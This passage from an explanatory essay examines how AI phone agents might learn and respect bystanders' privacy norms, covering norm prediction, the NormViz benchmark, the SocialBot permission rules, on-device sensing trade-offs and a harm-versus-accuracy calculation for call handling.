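| Colleague A | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Colleague B | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Colleague C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |

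If the agent uses the two most similar colleagues, it predicts −0.8 for Charlie and adopts a norm against naming him. Using all three would give −0.2, a much weaker objection. The method assumes that people who agree about ringtones and recordings also agree about naming people. It fails for anyone whose circumstances are unusual, such as Charlie on the day he complains about his manager.

Both studies of people's expectations took place in the United States, and evidence from one country may also mislead an agent in another. *NormViz* (2026) tests knowledge of norms from a wider range of cultures by showing models pairs of images, one that follows a norm and one that does not. People from each of 16 countries checked the images. A model has to judge both images in a pair correctly, because it could get one right from a superficial detail. A perfect score would only mean that the model knew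 common norms in those countries, and Charlie's own team could still have different ones.

### Teaching an agent by telling it

People can avoid some of this guesswork by stating what they want. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) presents SocialBot, a program that people teach privacy norms in ordinary sentences. A user might tell it, "Do not share my medical records," and later allow it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The program then has to work out what she now wants from conflicting statements.

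If Charlie could teach Alice's agent in this way, it would apply these rules:

- Whatever Charlie has not permitted is forbidden. (The researchers propose the opposite default for harmless actions such as walking.)
- A later, narrower permission creates an exception. If Charlie first forbids the agent to discuss his meetings and then allows it to tell Bob that he is in one, it may tell Bob.
- A later, broader prohibition cancels an earlier permission. If Charlie then forbids it to discuss his meetings again, it may no longer tell Bob.
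- A narrower prohibition limits a broader permission, whichever came first.
- If a permission and a prohibition overlap but neither is narrower, the prohibition wins wherever both apply.

Suppose Charlie says, "Don't tell Bob about my meetings," and later, "You may tell people about the staff meeting." Under the last rule, the agent still would not tell Bob about the staff meeting, although Charlie may have meant to allow it. The rule errs on the side of privacy, and Charlie can correct the result by mentioning Bob.

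Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 artificial dialogues covering the different kinds of conflict, and it answered every one correctly. This shows that the program can translate simple sentences into its formal rules and apply them consistently. But the dialogues were only about whether to share people's likes and dislikes, and their wording was much more regular than everyday speech.

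SocialBot also considers only one person's norms at a time. It can respect Charlie's wish that nobody hear about his meetings, but it cannot weigh that wish against Bob's need to know where Alice is. It treats a duty as a permission, too. If Alice told it, "You must tell me when Bob has an emergency," it would be allowed to tell her but would not form an intention to.

SocialBot's refusals can also reveal information. It says it doesn't know when it has no information, but says it can't say when it has information it may not share. Someone who asks what Charlie thinks of his manager's favorite restaurant could therefore learn that Charlie has expressed an opinion and wants to keep it private. Giving the same reply in both cases would prevent this, but unless that reply were neutral, the agent would sometimes claim not to know something it does know.

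### Observing bystanders in order to respect them

Alice's phone has to detect that Charlie is there before it can keep quiet for his sake. To learn what bothers him, it may have to recognize him and record when he scowls. Charlie might object to being monitored more than to the ringtone. The families in the speed-dating study reacted strongly against assistants that watched, listened or recorded, and preferred assistants that used other sources of information.

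One option is to process the sound on the phone, which could detect whether people are talking, pass only a "yes" or "no" to the ringer manager, and delete the sound at once. No company would then receive Charlie's voice, and Alice could not play it back later. This would remove much of the potential harm, but Charlie would still have to trust that the phone works this way. Luria and colleagues found that participants doubted the assistant would refrain from collecting data at other times, even when the researchers suggested it would be open about when it was sensing.

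An assistant could also use coarser signals, such as those from Marti and Schmandt's sensors. Without sensing anyone, a phone could check a calendar entry or get the house rules from a device in the theater. But coarse signals may not reassure people either. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which participants were uncomfortable with cameras in the home even after hearing that the cameras detected only presence and stored no images.

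People can also be more disturbed by one source of data than by another that reveals more about them. The families who disliked listening devices were comfortable with an assistant that used emails, texts, search histories and even medical records. An agent that avoids the microphone and reads Alice's email instead may learn far more about Charlie.

Developers could also train a model to disregard bystanders. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) proposes a test and a training method for models that should listen only to the main speaker and refuse questions about anyone else. An assistant trained this way would refuse to tell Alice what Dave whispered to Charlie, although the microphone would still pick up the whisper. Ignoring bystanders completely would also prevent a ringer from staying silent to avoid disturbing them.

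How much the agent has to observe depends on how it makes decisions. An agent that follows a norm of quiet in meetings only needs to detect that there is a meeting, while one that adds up payoffs or protects whoever is worst off has to estimate how each person would fare. So the approaches most sensitive to Charlie's situation require the most information about him. A reasonable compromise is to start with the norm of the setting and use personal details only if Charlie has offered them, for example by telling the agent that sudden noises make him ill.

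### How accurate is accurate enough

An imperfect agent can still do better than a phone with a fixed setting. Suppose again that one loud ring has a harm of 1 and a missed emergency has a harm of 100. The table compares the total harm from 1,000 calls under two fixed settings and two agents that try to identify urgent calls. Each agent is as accurate on urgent calls as on casual ones.

| Urgent calls per 1,000 | Always silent | Always ring | Agent, 78% accurate | Agent, 95% accurate |
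|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 446 | 109 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 243 | 56 |

If 10 calls in 1,000 are urgent, even the less accurate agent does less than half the harm of either fixed setting. If only 1 is urgent, that agent does more harm than a phone that always stays silent, because its many false alarms outweigh the one urgent call it might catch. A developer therefore needs to know how common urgent calls are to decide what accuracy is acceptable.

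Disclosure needs a stricter standard because it can't be undone. An agent that leaked something about a third person in 1% of its messages might look safe in a test, but at 20 messages a day it would leak about once every five days. When the agent is unsure whether a detail is appropriate, it can leave it out or ask Alice.

Average accuracy can also hide who suffers from the mistakes. An agent that reads Charlie correctly 95% of the time but Dave only 60% is not good enough for Dave, even if its average matches a human observer's. Dave may be harder to read because, for example, he comes from a country with different customs.

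A convincing test would therefore follow the agent from sensing to action in settings it had not seen, and count refusals as well as leaks. It would report results separately for the user, the caller and each group of bystanders, and compare them with what Alice would have done herself using an ordinary phone. It would also record what information the agent had to collect about Charlie and Dave to get its score.
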